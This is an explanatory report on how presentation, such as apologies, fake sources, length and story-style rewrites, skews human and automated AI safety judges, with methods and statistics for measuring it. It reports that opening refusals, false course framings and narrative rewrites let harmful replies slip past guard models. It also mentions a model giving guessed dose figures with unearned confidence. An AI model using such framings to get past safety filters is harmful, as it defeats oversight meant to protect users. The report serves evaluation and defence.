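# How presentation distorts judgements of AI safety, and how to measure and correct it

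## What presentation is and when it distorts a safety judgement

People mostly judge the safety of an AI system by reading its replies or reports that others write about it. They ask whether a chatbot's reply would help someone do harm, which of two replies is safer, or whether a developer's evidence justifies releasing a model. Other AI models now do much of this reading. Every judge, human or AI, takes in substance and presentation together. Substance is the content that makes an output or system safe or unsafe. Presentation, or polish, is whatever can change while the output says and does the same thing, such as its length, layout, fluency and tone. Presentation distorts a safety judgement when changing only the presentation changes a verdict that should have stayed the same.

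### Four kinds of judge

A reward model scores a language model's outputs by predicting which ones people would prefer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces back to economics, philosophy and optimal control. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model on these picks, called preference data. Because developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores, faults in the reward model change how the language model behaves. If the reward model has a length bias, meaning it scores longer or shorter outputs higher than their quality explains, the language model will drift towards that length.

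An automatic safety judge is a language model that labels or compares outputs for safety. Some are general models with a grading prompt. Others are guard models, built to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe and often used as filters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for language models as judges: measuring a model's performance, improving a model during training, and labelling data. Most published jailbreak success rates (how often a trick gets a model to comply with a harmful request) come from automatic judges, and in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* a set of evaluator models decides which responses count as violations. Filters act on live conversations. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, describes a detector that screens all traffic for signs of cyber misuse and passes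 what it flags to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

Human raters score or compare AI outputs. Their choices help train reward models, and their labels are the usual standard for evaluating automatic judges. For example, in *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had three trained annotators compare each of 2,303 pairs of replies, then tested models against the majority view.

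External reviewers are people or organizations outside the developer who assess its system or its safety claims. Some attack the system directly. For example, the firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards. Others work mainly from documents, which may include a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if correct, invalidate a step in the argument.

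Models' safety scores can differ by only a small amount. On harmful requests sent without a system prompt, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. If a grader favoured one model's manner and so misgraded two replies in a hundred, that would be enough to erase the 1.67-point difference.

### Kinds of presentation

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the answer is three to four days. The presentation of this answer can change in at least six ways while the advice stays the same.

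| Kind of presentation | Example |
|---|---|
| Length | The reply restates the question, gives the answer, then gives it again in other words |
| Formatting | The answer appears as a bold heading with a bullet point under it |
| Fluency | "Fridge ok 3–4 day" becomes "It keeps in the fridge for three to four days" |
| Expressed confidence | "It most certainly keeps for three to four days" |
| Safety-sounding tone | "I'm sorry, I have to be careful with food questions. It keeps for three to four days" |
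| Institutional signal | "According to food safety experts, it keeps for three to four days" |

An institutional signal is a cue about who stands behind a claim, such as a citation, credential, endorsement, certificate or official-looking report. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes implicit biases, which arise from style, length or the format of the reasoning, from explicit ones, which arise from outside attributes such as authority and popularity. The distinction has some practical use, because an evaluator can strip the formatting from a reply, but someone has to check an endorsement. The order in which two replies appear can also sway a judge, though order is part of the test, not the reply.

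The lower rows of the table don't fit the definition neatly, since "according to food safety experts" is itself a small claim. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Style Over Substance*, where they added fixed sentences before or after otherwise unchanged replies. They report two kinds of addition separately. Tone-only additions, such as a disclaimer or a moralising close, are pure commentary. Claim-adding ones, such as a false statement that the material is for a university course, assert something a critic could dispute.

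### How presentation becomes a confound

A confound is a feature that moves the judgement and varies along with the thing judged, so that observers mistake its effect for that of the substance. Presentation can play this part because two routes lead from substance to verdict:

substance → verdict

substance → presentation → verdict

The first arrow of the lower route reflects how language models ordinarily write safe replies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that models commonly apologise when they refuse unsafe requests, often cite sources in safe replies on misinformation topics, and tend to follow a refusal with an offer to help with something else. The problem is the last arrow, where the judge responds to the presentation itself. A judge that responds to the apology will give much the same verdicts on everyday replies as one that responds to the refusal.

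Substance and presentation can be correlated because they share a cause, even if substance doesn't cause presentation. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give an example from product reviews. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and readers also vote book reviews helpful more often, then an upbeat tone will predict helpfulness without causing it. Similarly, politeness would predict safety if a developer trained its models heavily for safety and also gave them a polite house style. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes such a feature as informative about the label even though changing the feature would not change the label, and warns that the correlation may reverse in another setting.

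Veitch and colleagues also state exactly what freedom from such an influence would mean. Let *z* be the presentation, and let *X(z)* be the text as it would read with presentation *z* and all else fixed. A judge *f* is counterfactually invariant to presentation if

*f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))* for every *z* and *z′*.

Ordinary data almost never contain two versions of the same reply that differ only in presentation. An evaluator can write the missing version to create such a matched pair, or use style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates a model's score with length and formatting held equal.

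### Information, content or distortion

Some features of presentation should be allowed to affect a safety judgement. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides the attributes of an answer into causal ones that determine its quality, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. This division may be adequate for training a reward model on general questions, but it is too coarse for safety, where the same feature can provide useful evidence, matter in its own right, or mislead.

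A feature is substance rather than presentation if changing it alone changes the correct verdict. The MLCommons benchmark treats financial, medical, legal or electoral advice as a violation when it lacks a disclaimer. Under that standard, adding one sentence can make an unacceptable reply acceptable, and a judge that ignored disclaimers would be wrong. The same sentence above instructions for a weapon is only presentation, because it does not change the correct verdict. More caution is also not always better, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model's fewer excessive or judgmental caveats as an improvement. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether a given dependence is spurious for the use at hand. In practice, nobody can call a shift in verdicts a bias without a written standard to compare it with.

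Other features don't change the correct verdict but are still evidence about it. In another example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful. Clear writing similarly matters in external review, where UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants non-specialists to understand the headline findings of evaluation reports. A preference for tidy layout isn't automatically a defect either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models diverge from human preferences far less over structure than over vagueness or jargon. But this kind of evidence is reliable only while nobody has a reason to manufacture it. For example, length stops being a sign of detail once training rewards it.

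Presentation distorts a safety judgement when it moves the verdict away from what the content warrants. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant illustrate this with a set of tweets asserting that chemtrails are real. They add "According to Wikipedia and academic research" at the start and an invented source at the end, neither of which makes the tweets less false.

Some features resist sorting until one knows who is judging and by what rule.

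An accurate hedge is part of a reply's content, even though it looks like tone. Take the reply "I am about 70% sure that these two medicines are safe together." If statements like this prove true about seven times in ten, readers can use the hedge to decide how far to rely on the advice, and deleting it makes the reply more dangerous. If the model attaches the same words to everything, the hedge is uninformative. A judge needs a run of replies with known outcomes to tell which is the case. Unearned confidence makes it harder for readers to decide how far to rely on a reply, as in a case Anthropic describes. Expert testers worked with an early version of the model behind Fable 5.1, without its harmlessness safeguards. Its replies played down practical obstacles until the testers pushed back, and some of its yield and dose figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the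 model caught such errors more often, so the confident tone misled only some readers.

Whether a citation serves as evidence depends even more on the judge. A judge who can open the source can use the citation to check the claim, but otherwise it is only an institutional signal. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences between answers to scientific questions. The human annotators had access to the cited sources. The model judges did not, but they still showed preferences about citations. For them a citation could be at best a hint, even though they read the same text as the annotators.

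Some replies refuse a request and then give related detail anyway. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name an injection dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Many replies of this type discouraged drug use, but the graders, applying a deliberately conservative standard, still flagged them for the procedural detail. The refusal and the discouragement are both presentation if the standard is only whether the reply contains usable detail, but a standard based on likely harm to the user might reasonably give the discouragement some weight.

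Layout can also affect how safe a response is. Numbered steps are harmless decoration in an essay, but they may make a dangerous procedure easier to follow, which gives a judge good reason to consider them.

### A judge that knows only apologies

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant raise the possibility that 80% of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology. Adding some invented numbers shows what would follow. Take 100 replies with correct labels:

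| | With apology | Without apology |
|---|---|---|
| 50 safe replies | 40 | 10 |
| 50 unsafe replies | 5 | 45 |

A hypothetical judge labels a reply safe if it contains an apology and unsafe otherwise. It labels 40 safe replies and 45 unsafe ones correctly, so it agrees with the correct labels 85% of the time. It makes only five false negatives, which are unsafe replies judged safe. By these measures it looks like a good judge. The eleven real models that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested agreed with human raters on 62 to 71% of comparisons, though on a different task.

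Adding "I'm sorry" to the start of every unsafe reply, with no other change, makes the judge pass all 50. The flip rate is the share of replies the judge first judged correctly whose verdict changes when only the presentation changes. On unsafe replies it is 45 out of 45, or 100%. The judge's overall agreement falls to 40%. Repeating the test would not reveal this problem, because the rule always returns the same answer to the same text. Its noise floor, which is how often a judge changes its verdict on identical input, is zero.

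A second judge assesses the substance of each reply but makes some mistakes, missing five unsafe replies and wrongly flagging ten safe ones. Its agreement on the original set is also 85%, with the same number of false negatives, but it still catches 45 of the 50 unsafe replies after the apologies are added. Only 15 of the original replies could have exposed the first judge, namely the ten safe ones without an apology and the five unsafe ones with one, and a single agreement figure doesn't separate them from the rest.

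*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) deliberately added this kind of pattern to training data. It added one fixed flattering prefix to preferred answers with probability 0.8 and to rejected answers with probability 0.2, then trained reward models on the result. If the additions are independent, the prefix appears only on the preferred answer in 64% of pairs and only on the rejected answer in 4%. A model that picked the answer with the prefix in those pairs, and guessed in the remaining 32%, would pick the preferred answer 80% of the time without using anything else in the answers.

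Real judges are rarely this crude, but an added apology did sway most of the models that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, and models that agreed more with humans were not reliably harder to sway. In the terms that Chehbouni and colleagues take from measurement theory, agreement with human ratings is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that two measurements of the same thing move together, but it doesn't establish what either one measures. If apologies also sway the human raters, this shared bias will raise agreement.

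## How to isolate the effect of presentation

To expose a judge that only recognises apologies, an evaluator has to change the presentation of a reply, keep its substance the same, and see whether the verdict moves. The test has seven steps:

1. Choose one feature of presentation and write down exactly what will change.
2. Make a matched pair from each reply, with and without the feature.
3. Have people check that both versions deserve the same verdict.
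4. Run the judge on both versions with the same prompt and settings.
5. Run the judge again on identical inputs to find its noise floor.
6. Count how many verdicts move in each direction and test whether one direction dominates.
7. Report the size of the effect with an interval around it.

The statistics in the later steps are fairly routine. Making pairs that really differ in only one way is much harder.

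### Making the pairs

The safest way to preserve a reply's substance is to add fixed text before or after it and leave the reply unchanged. Zhou and colleagues did this 2,700 times and confirmed with a byte-level check that every original reply was intact, so any harmful detail was still there for the judge to find. But added text can't make the reply itself more fluent or turn its paragraphs into bullet points. It can also carry more than one feature. The refusal that Zhou and colleagues placed before harmful replies also called what followed hypothetical, and they didn't test the two parts separately, so they can't say which one swayed the judges.

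A language model can rewrite a reply in almost any style, so researchers can use one to test features that they can't test with fixed text. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) used a model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news copy and stories. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels 99 to 100% of the time, so changes in the judges' verdicts were unlikely to come from changes in content. One judge missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories.

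Rewrites don't always preserve meaning this well. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers checked rewrites of 282 claims and found only 81.8% consistent in meaning with the originals. The figure was lowest, at 74.5%, when the rewriter was told to make the text score well with reviewers, which is close to what someone polishing a safety report might ask for. Agreement among the researchers was low (kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The 81.8% isn't directly comparable with the 99 to 100%, since a reply can change slightly in meaning and remain just as harmful. But a slight change might still alter a judge's verdict on a borderline reply.

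A human check is useful even when the original text is untouched. Two annotators working with Zhou and colleagues looked at 145 items and found the content unchanged in all of them. Of the 100 items in which a verdict had flipped, they confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful detail. One annotator was sensibly kept unaware of the hypothesis and of which items had flipped, but saw only 40 items.

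The rewriter should also come from a different model family than the judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used Command R to make replies longer, then tested Command R and a larger model from the same family as judges. They warn that a judge may favour text from its own family, which weakens their results on length for those two models.

An evaluator can also use existing data instead of pairs, comparing the average score of replies that have a feature with the average score of replies that don't. This takes little work and uses replies that models or people really wrote. It can show that long replies get higher scores in a given dataset, but a confound may be the reason. Regression can adjust only for confounds that the evaluator has measured.

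### Why one rewrite can mislead

When a language model rewrites a reply to change one feature, it tends to tidy up other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever they had asked it to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the chosen feature with the effect of the tidying.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. The rewriter first removes the feature, then puts it back, and the evaluator compares the two rewrites with each other. The original drops out of the comparison. Let *R* be the score from a reward model, *y* an original reply that has the feature, *y*₀ the rewrite without it, and *y*₀₁ the second rewrite, which has the feature again. The two estimates of the effect are

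one rewrite: *R(y) − R(y₀)*

two rewrites: *R(y₀₁) − R(y₀)*

If a reply starts without the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. The estimator, RATE, averages the differences over all replies.

One of their examples shows why the second rewrite matters. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not, and added typos to the reviews that started with one. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began with "It" again, still had no typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect.

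Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two conditions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature. For example, the model must be as likely to fix a typo in either case. Second, these changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. An evaluator can apply the method to a yes-or-no judge by counting unsafe as 1 and safe as 0. The second condition is then less plausible, because fixing a typo can only change the verdict on replies near the judge's threshold.

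One study compared three estimates in settings where the correct answer was roughly known. Each setting used datasets built so that the feature of interest was more and more strongly correlated with something else. A good estimate should not change as that correlation increases.

| Feature and what it was correlated with | Expected effect | Existing data | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
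| Starting with a vowel, correlated with typos | About zero | Increasingly wrong | Increasingly wrong | Near zero |
| Length, correlated with positive sentiment (scored by a sentiment classifier) | About zero | Moves strongly with the correlation | Near zero, but drifts negative | Near zero, no drift |
| Helpfulness, correlated with complexity | Positive and constant | Grows with the correlation | Nearly constant | Nearly constant, and steadier |

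On several leading reward models, comparing existing replies gave much larger effects than RATE did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of measuring it from existing data. In a reward model designed to reduce length bias, they found that the bias had fallen by less than the uncorrected figures implied. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled tests, because nobody knows the true effect of length on these models, but it does show that the choice of method can change the conclusion.

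Rewriting twice cancels only the changes that happen in both directions. In one RATE sample, the original reply called potatoes, okra and other vegetables "popular choices". Asked for a more negative version, GPT-4o wrote "unpopular choices", then praised the vegetables again in the second rewrite. A factual claim changed along with the tone, so RATE includes the effect of that claim in its estimate of the effect of tone. Length has the same problem if a rewriter adds details when lengthening a reply and removes them when shortening it. In a harmful reply, those details could be what makes it dangerous.

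There is some evidence that the direction of a rewrite matters. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), one automatic grader gave direct rewrites an average of 9.4 out of 10 for adding a feature but 8.0 for removing it, and another gave them 9.4 and 8.4. The lower scores for removal make the first condition less safe to assume, though they don't prove that the side effects differ, so RATE still needs the human check in step 3. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each with RATE cost only about $60.

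The choice of feature can also cause problems, because some features make no sense for some replies. Neutral questions about folding clothes, for example, have no obvious sentiment, and GPT-4o ended up asking whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". The evaluator should leave out replies to which the feature doesn't apply.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge reads 300 harmful replies and catches 280. An evaluator restyles all 300, has people confirm that they are as harmful as before, and runs the judge again. These are the (invented) results:

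| | Restyled version judged unsafe | Restyled version judged safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judged unsafe | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Original judged safe | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 244 | 56 | 300 |

The flip rate is 14.3% (40 of the 280 replies that the judge first got right). The false negative rate rises from 6.7% (20 of 300) to 18.7% (56 of 300). Unlike the flip rate, the false negative rate accounts for the four replies that the judge caught only after restyling.

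Some of these changes could be noise. If restyling made no difference, the two runs would be interchangeable, and a changed verdict would be as likely to go one way as the other. The exact McNemar test therefore ignores the 256 unchanged verdicts and treats the 44 changed ones as tosses of a fair coin. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 4, where C(44, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 44:

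*p* = 2 × [C(44, 0) + C(44, 1) + C(44, 2) + C(44, 3) + C(44, 4)] / 2⁴⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸

That is about 1 in 59 million, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the imbalance.

When fewer judgements change, the result can depend on which version of McNemar's test is used. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) finds that the exact test is too cautious and recommends the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. For a split of 7 to 1, the exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-*p* test 0.039, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The mid-*p* test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios examined. An evaluator who tries many styles also has to correct for the number of tests, as Zhou and colleagues did for their nine additions.

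Style can affect a judge's verdicts even when the changes split evenly between the two directions. If 15 verdicts had moved in each direction, the false negative rate would have stayed at 6.7% and the McNemar test would have given *p* = 1, but the flip rate would still have been 5.4%. Whether 5.4% is high depends on how often the judge's verdicts flip when the style stays the same.

If the noise floor is 2%, five or six of the 280 caught replies would change on a plain rerun, compared with 40 after restyling. The 95% Wilson interval for the flip rate is 10.7% to 18.9%, so even its lower end is more than five times the floor. The floor is also an estimate. If it comes from six changes in 300 replies, its 95% interval is 0.9% to 4.3%, which is still well below the flip rate.

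Many judges have a noise floor above zero even at temperature zero, where the model picks its most likely output each time, though evaluators often assume otherwise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports floors from 0.13% to between 5 and 10% for four judges at temperature zero, and about 40% on close calls. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute part of this to servers that process requests in batches, which slightly changes the computation, but the change only matters when the judge is nearly undecided. A noise floor measured on someone else's dataset is therefore not much use, since that dataset may contain fewer close calls.

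The evaluator should run the judge more than once on the restyled replies as well as on the originals. When Zhou and colleagues did this, one judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of the original replies but on 10.0% of those with a refusal added at the start. Restyling had made the judge less consistent, so some of the verdict changes it seemed to cause might not have appeared on a second run. Taking the majority verdict of three runs for each version removes most of this inconsistency. The measured rate of disagreement also depends on how the evaluator counts it. If runs are independent, the share of replies with any disagreement among three runs is 1.5 times the share that differ between two runs.

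For the final report, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Wilson's interval for a single proportion and the Bonett–Price interval for a difference between paired proportions. In the example, false negatives rise by 12.0 percentage points, with a Bonett–Price interval of 7.7 to 16.1.

Both intervals are calculated as if the 300 replies were independent. If they are five replies to each of 60 prompts, the intervals will probably be too narrow, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on grouped questions like these. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

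### Comparing two systems

The same kind of error can make one system look safer than another. Suppose that two models each give unsafe replies to 30% of harmful requests, but one writes plainly and the other writes polished prose. The judge never flags a safe reply. It misses 5% of the plain unsafe replies and 20% of the polished ones. The measured rates are

plain model: 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%

polished model: 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%

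The polished model appears safer by 4.5 points, although the two are equally unsafe. Collecting more data makes this false difference more likely to be statistically significant. With 1,000 replies from each model, an ordinary significance test gives *p* ≈ 0.02, and an evaluator who relied on it would wrongly report that one model is safer.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If a system's true rate of unsafe replies is *α*, the expected measured rate is

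TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Two equally safe systems will generally get different scores unless both rates are the same for both.

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still rate one as less safe. In one example, two systems each give unsafe replies half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. It catches 76% of the first system's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, which gives a measured unsafe rate of 46%. For the second system, it catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%.

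Researchers studying jailbreaks noticed that two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful behaviour. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the problem with 6,642 human labels and found that judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the reply and which attack produced it. The paper warns that a model may look robust because its style causes false negatives. Its data can't show how often this happens, because people labelled only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. To estimate false negatives, people also have to label some of the replies that the judge passed, separately for each system. In the invented case, if we know that the judge catches 80% of the polished model's unsafe replies, we can divide the measured 24% by 0.80 to get the true rate of 30%.

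### When the judge compares two replies

Many judges choose the safer of two replies instead of labelling each one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant use two tests for such judges.

In the tie test, the judge compares a reply with a restyled copy of itself. Both have the same substance, so the right answer is a tie. The evaluator presents each pair in both orders and averages the results, so that a preference for whichever reply comes first isn't mistaken for a preference for the style. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the restyled copy wins minus the percentage that the original wins. If the copy wins 60%, the original wins 10% and the rest are ties, the score is +50. A judge can score zero either by always answering "tie" or by picking each version half the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count both as unbiased, but the second judge never gives the right answer, so the share of ties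 is worth reporting too.

The win-rate test uses replies from two models. Suppose model A wins 50% of comparisons with model B. The evaluator adds an apology to all of A's replies, and A's win rate rises by 8 points to 58%. The evaluator then goes back to the original replies and adds the apology to B's instead, and B's win rate rises by 4 points. The average shift is 6 points. If the judge ignored the apology, there would be no shift beyond the judge's noise.

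The two tests can give very different results. With an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo scored +97 on the tie test but had a win-rate shift of only 15 points. The two versions in the tie test differ only in the apology, so even a slight preference can decide every pair. The win-rate test compares replies from different models, where a difference in substance can outweigh that preference. The tie test is therefore better for detecting a preference, and the win-rate test is better for estimating how much it would alter a comparison of models. But the win-rate shift also depends on which models are compared. If one of them nearly always gives the safer reply, few pairs will be close enough for an apology to change the verdict.

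The noise floor has to be measured with the same statistic as the effect. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran GPT-4 Turbo on identical inputs, 5.7% of its individual choices changed, but the win rate moved by only 0.5 points because most of the changes cancelled out. A 3-point shift in the win rate would therefore be six times the normal variation, though it would look like noise if compared with the 5.7%.

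## Testing automatic safety judges

Researchers have run tests like these on more than twenty models acting as safety judges. Most judges ignored most changes in presentation. But several passed harmful replies they would otherwise have caught when the replies included a particular kind of added sentence or were written in a particular style. These weaknesses differ from judge to judge, and many of the models are now old, so a reassuring result for one judge can't replace a test of another.

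### Sentences added to an unchanged reply

Zhou and colleagues used 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of jailbreak attempts. Half were harmful and half were refusals. Six of the nine additions make a harmful reply sound safer, and the other three make a refusal sound dangerous. They tested eight judges: a keyword matcher, two guard models, three general chat models, and GPT-4o-mini with two different grading prompts. The table gives flip rates on harmful replies for three of the additions, with GPT-4o-mini under its ordinary prompt.

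| Judge | Token refusal at the start | False claim of a university course | Moral reflection at the start | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

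The token refusal changed 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts from unsafe to safe, and only two verdicts changed from safe to unsafe. Taking the majority verdict of three runs barely helped, as the flip rate was still 18.2%. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, made more errors with a preface that falsely described the material as part of a university course. Its errors were also very consistent, with 11.9% of the replies judged safe in all three runs.

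None of the nine additions had a measurable effect on OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Its highest flip rate was 1.2%, which is below its noise floor. DeepSeek-Chat's low flip rates are weaker evidence of robustness, because its judgements changed so often on identical input that the test couldn't have detected a small effect.

Some additions made judges stricter. Adding a disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch 10 harmful replies it had missed, and adding a moralising close led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 it had missed. Perhaps these judges treat a disclaimer as a sign that the text contains something that needs one.

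Additions that change only the tone had much less effect than those that also make a claim. The flip rate for tone-only additions was 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, compared with 6.2% and 5.3% for claim-adding ones. No other language model exceeded 0.6% on tone-only additions. Even the tone-only rates are several times the noise floor, but no tone-only addition produced a statistically clear shift towards missing harm after correction for the number of tests. The 19.9% is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary disclaimer. It is more relevant to replies that open with a refusal and then comply, which models sometimes write without an attacker adding the refusal.

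The errors were also more common for some models and topics than others. The token refusal flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of the harmful replies from Vicuna-13B and 26% of those from Llama-2-7B, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An evaluator comparing these four models with this judge would therefore overestimate the safety of the two open models the most. By topic, the flip rate was 46% for disinformation and zero for malware, though there were only 17 malware replies. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code.

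The refusal in this test came with a hypothetical framing, so either might have caused the effect. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that a plain refusal at the start of a harmful reply was enough to mislead three small open models from 2024. It flipped 39% of Phi-3.5-mini's correct verdicts, 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 88% of Qwen2.5-3B's. The last two figures rest on just 47 and 16 replies, because those judges had initially caught so few harmful replies. The HarmBench classifier, which was trained specifically to label jailbreak results, changed only 0.4% of its verdicts. Two annotators checked 80 of the flipped replies and found that all 80 still contained the harmful material. The opening refusal had at first misled one of the annotators in two cases.

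In the human check by Zhou and colleagues, annotators confirmed 90 of 100 flips as errors, including all 44 that made a harmful reply look safe. The ten unconfirmed flips were all on replies labelled as refusals, so the check is stronger for harmful replies than the overall figure suggests. However, about half of the 100 flips came from the keyword matcher, and only 15 involved GPT-4o-mini.

The replies are a bigger limitation, because they came from models that were already two generations old and about 60% of them stopped mid-sentence at a length limit. The cut-off is the same in both versions of each pair, so it can't explain the flips, but complete replies from a newer model might be easier or harder to judge. The general chat models were also the small or mid-sized models in their makers' ranges.

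### Rewriting the reply

Resistance to added sentences doesn't guarantee resistance to a change in the writing itself. Eiras and colleagues tested the same HarmBench classifier, along with three other guard models from 2024, on replies rewritten in different styles. These are the shares of 50 harmful replies that each judge missed:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
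| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

In Gao's test, presenting an unchanged reply as dialogue from a novel had flipped only 1.5% of the HarmBench classifier's correct verdicts. When a model rewrote the replies as stories, the classifier missed three times as many harmful ones. It may have learned to recognise harmful text partly by its usual instructional style, although neither study tests this. An evaluator who only added sentences to the replies, without rewriting them, would have concluded that the classifier was robust to changes in style.

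Llama Guard 3 caught harmful replies rewritten as stories at least as well as the originals, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the safe stories, up from 12% of the original safe replies. With bullet points, every judge got one or two more replies in 100 right, which could easily be chance. Text written deliberately to fool a judge did far more damage than these ordinary styles, in the worst case making a judge pass every harmful reply.

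Smaller changes to layout and wording seem to matter less for a yes-or-no verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) altered the spacing, wording and length of replies from two safety benchmarks. Four general models tested as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were mostly robust to these changes, but the test used only ten replies from each benchmark. A judge that made no errors on ten replies could still have a true error rate as high as 28%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval. The same judges were less stable when they graded student essays from 1 to 6. A judge that scores harm on a scale may likewise be less stable than one that only labels replies safe or unsafe, because a small shift in assessment changes the label only if it crosses the threshold.

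Guard models are less stable under paraphrase, according to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which tested six versions of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Rewording a text changed its label less than 1% of the time when the model had confidently labelled it safe, but between 36% and 75% of the time when the model had confidently labelled it unsafe. These rates probably rest on few texts, but the gap is too large to ignore, and it is dangerous because rewording can get a text that was labelled unsafe relabelled as safe.

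### Choosing the safer of two replies

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested eleven models as judges that compare two replies. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and come from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Command R families. The table gives the lowest and highest model scores in each of the two tests. A positive score means the model favoured the changed reply or, for order, the reply that came first.

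| Change | Tie test | Shift in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Fake source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of more help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Order of the replies | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

Nine of the eleven judges preferred the apologetic copy by at least 39 points in the tie test. The same nine moved towards the apologetic model in the win-rate test, but by at most 15 points. Command R rated apologetic answers less favourably in both tests. Command R Plus, a larger model from the same family, was almost unaffected.

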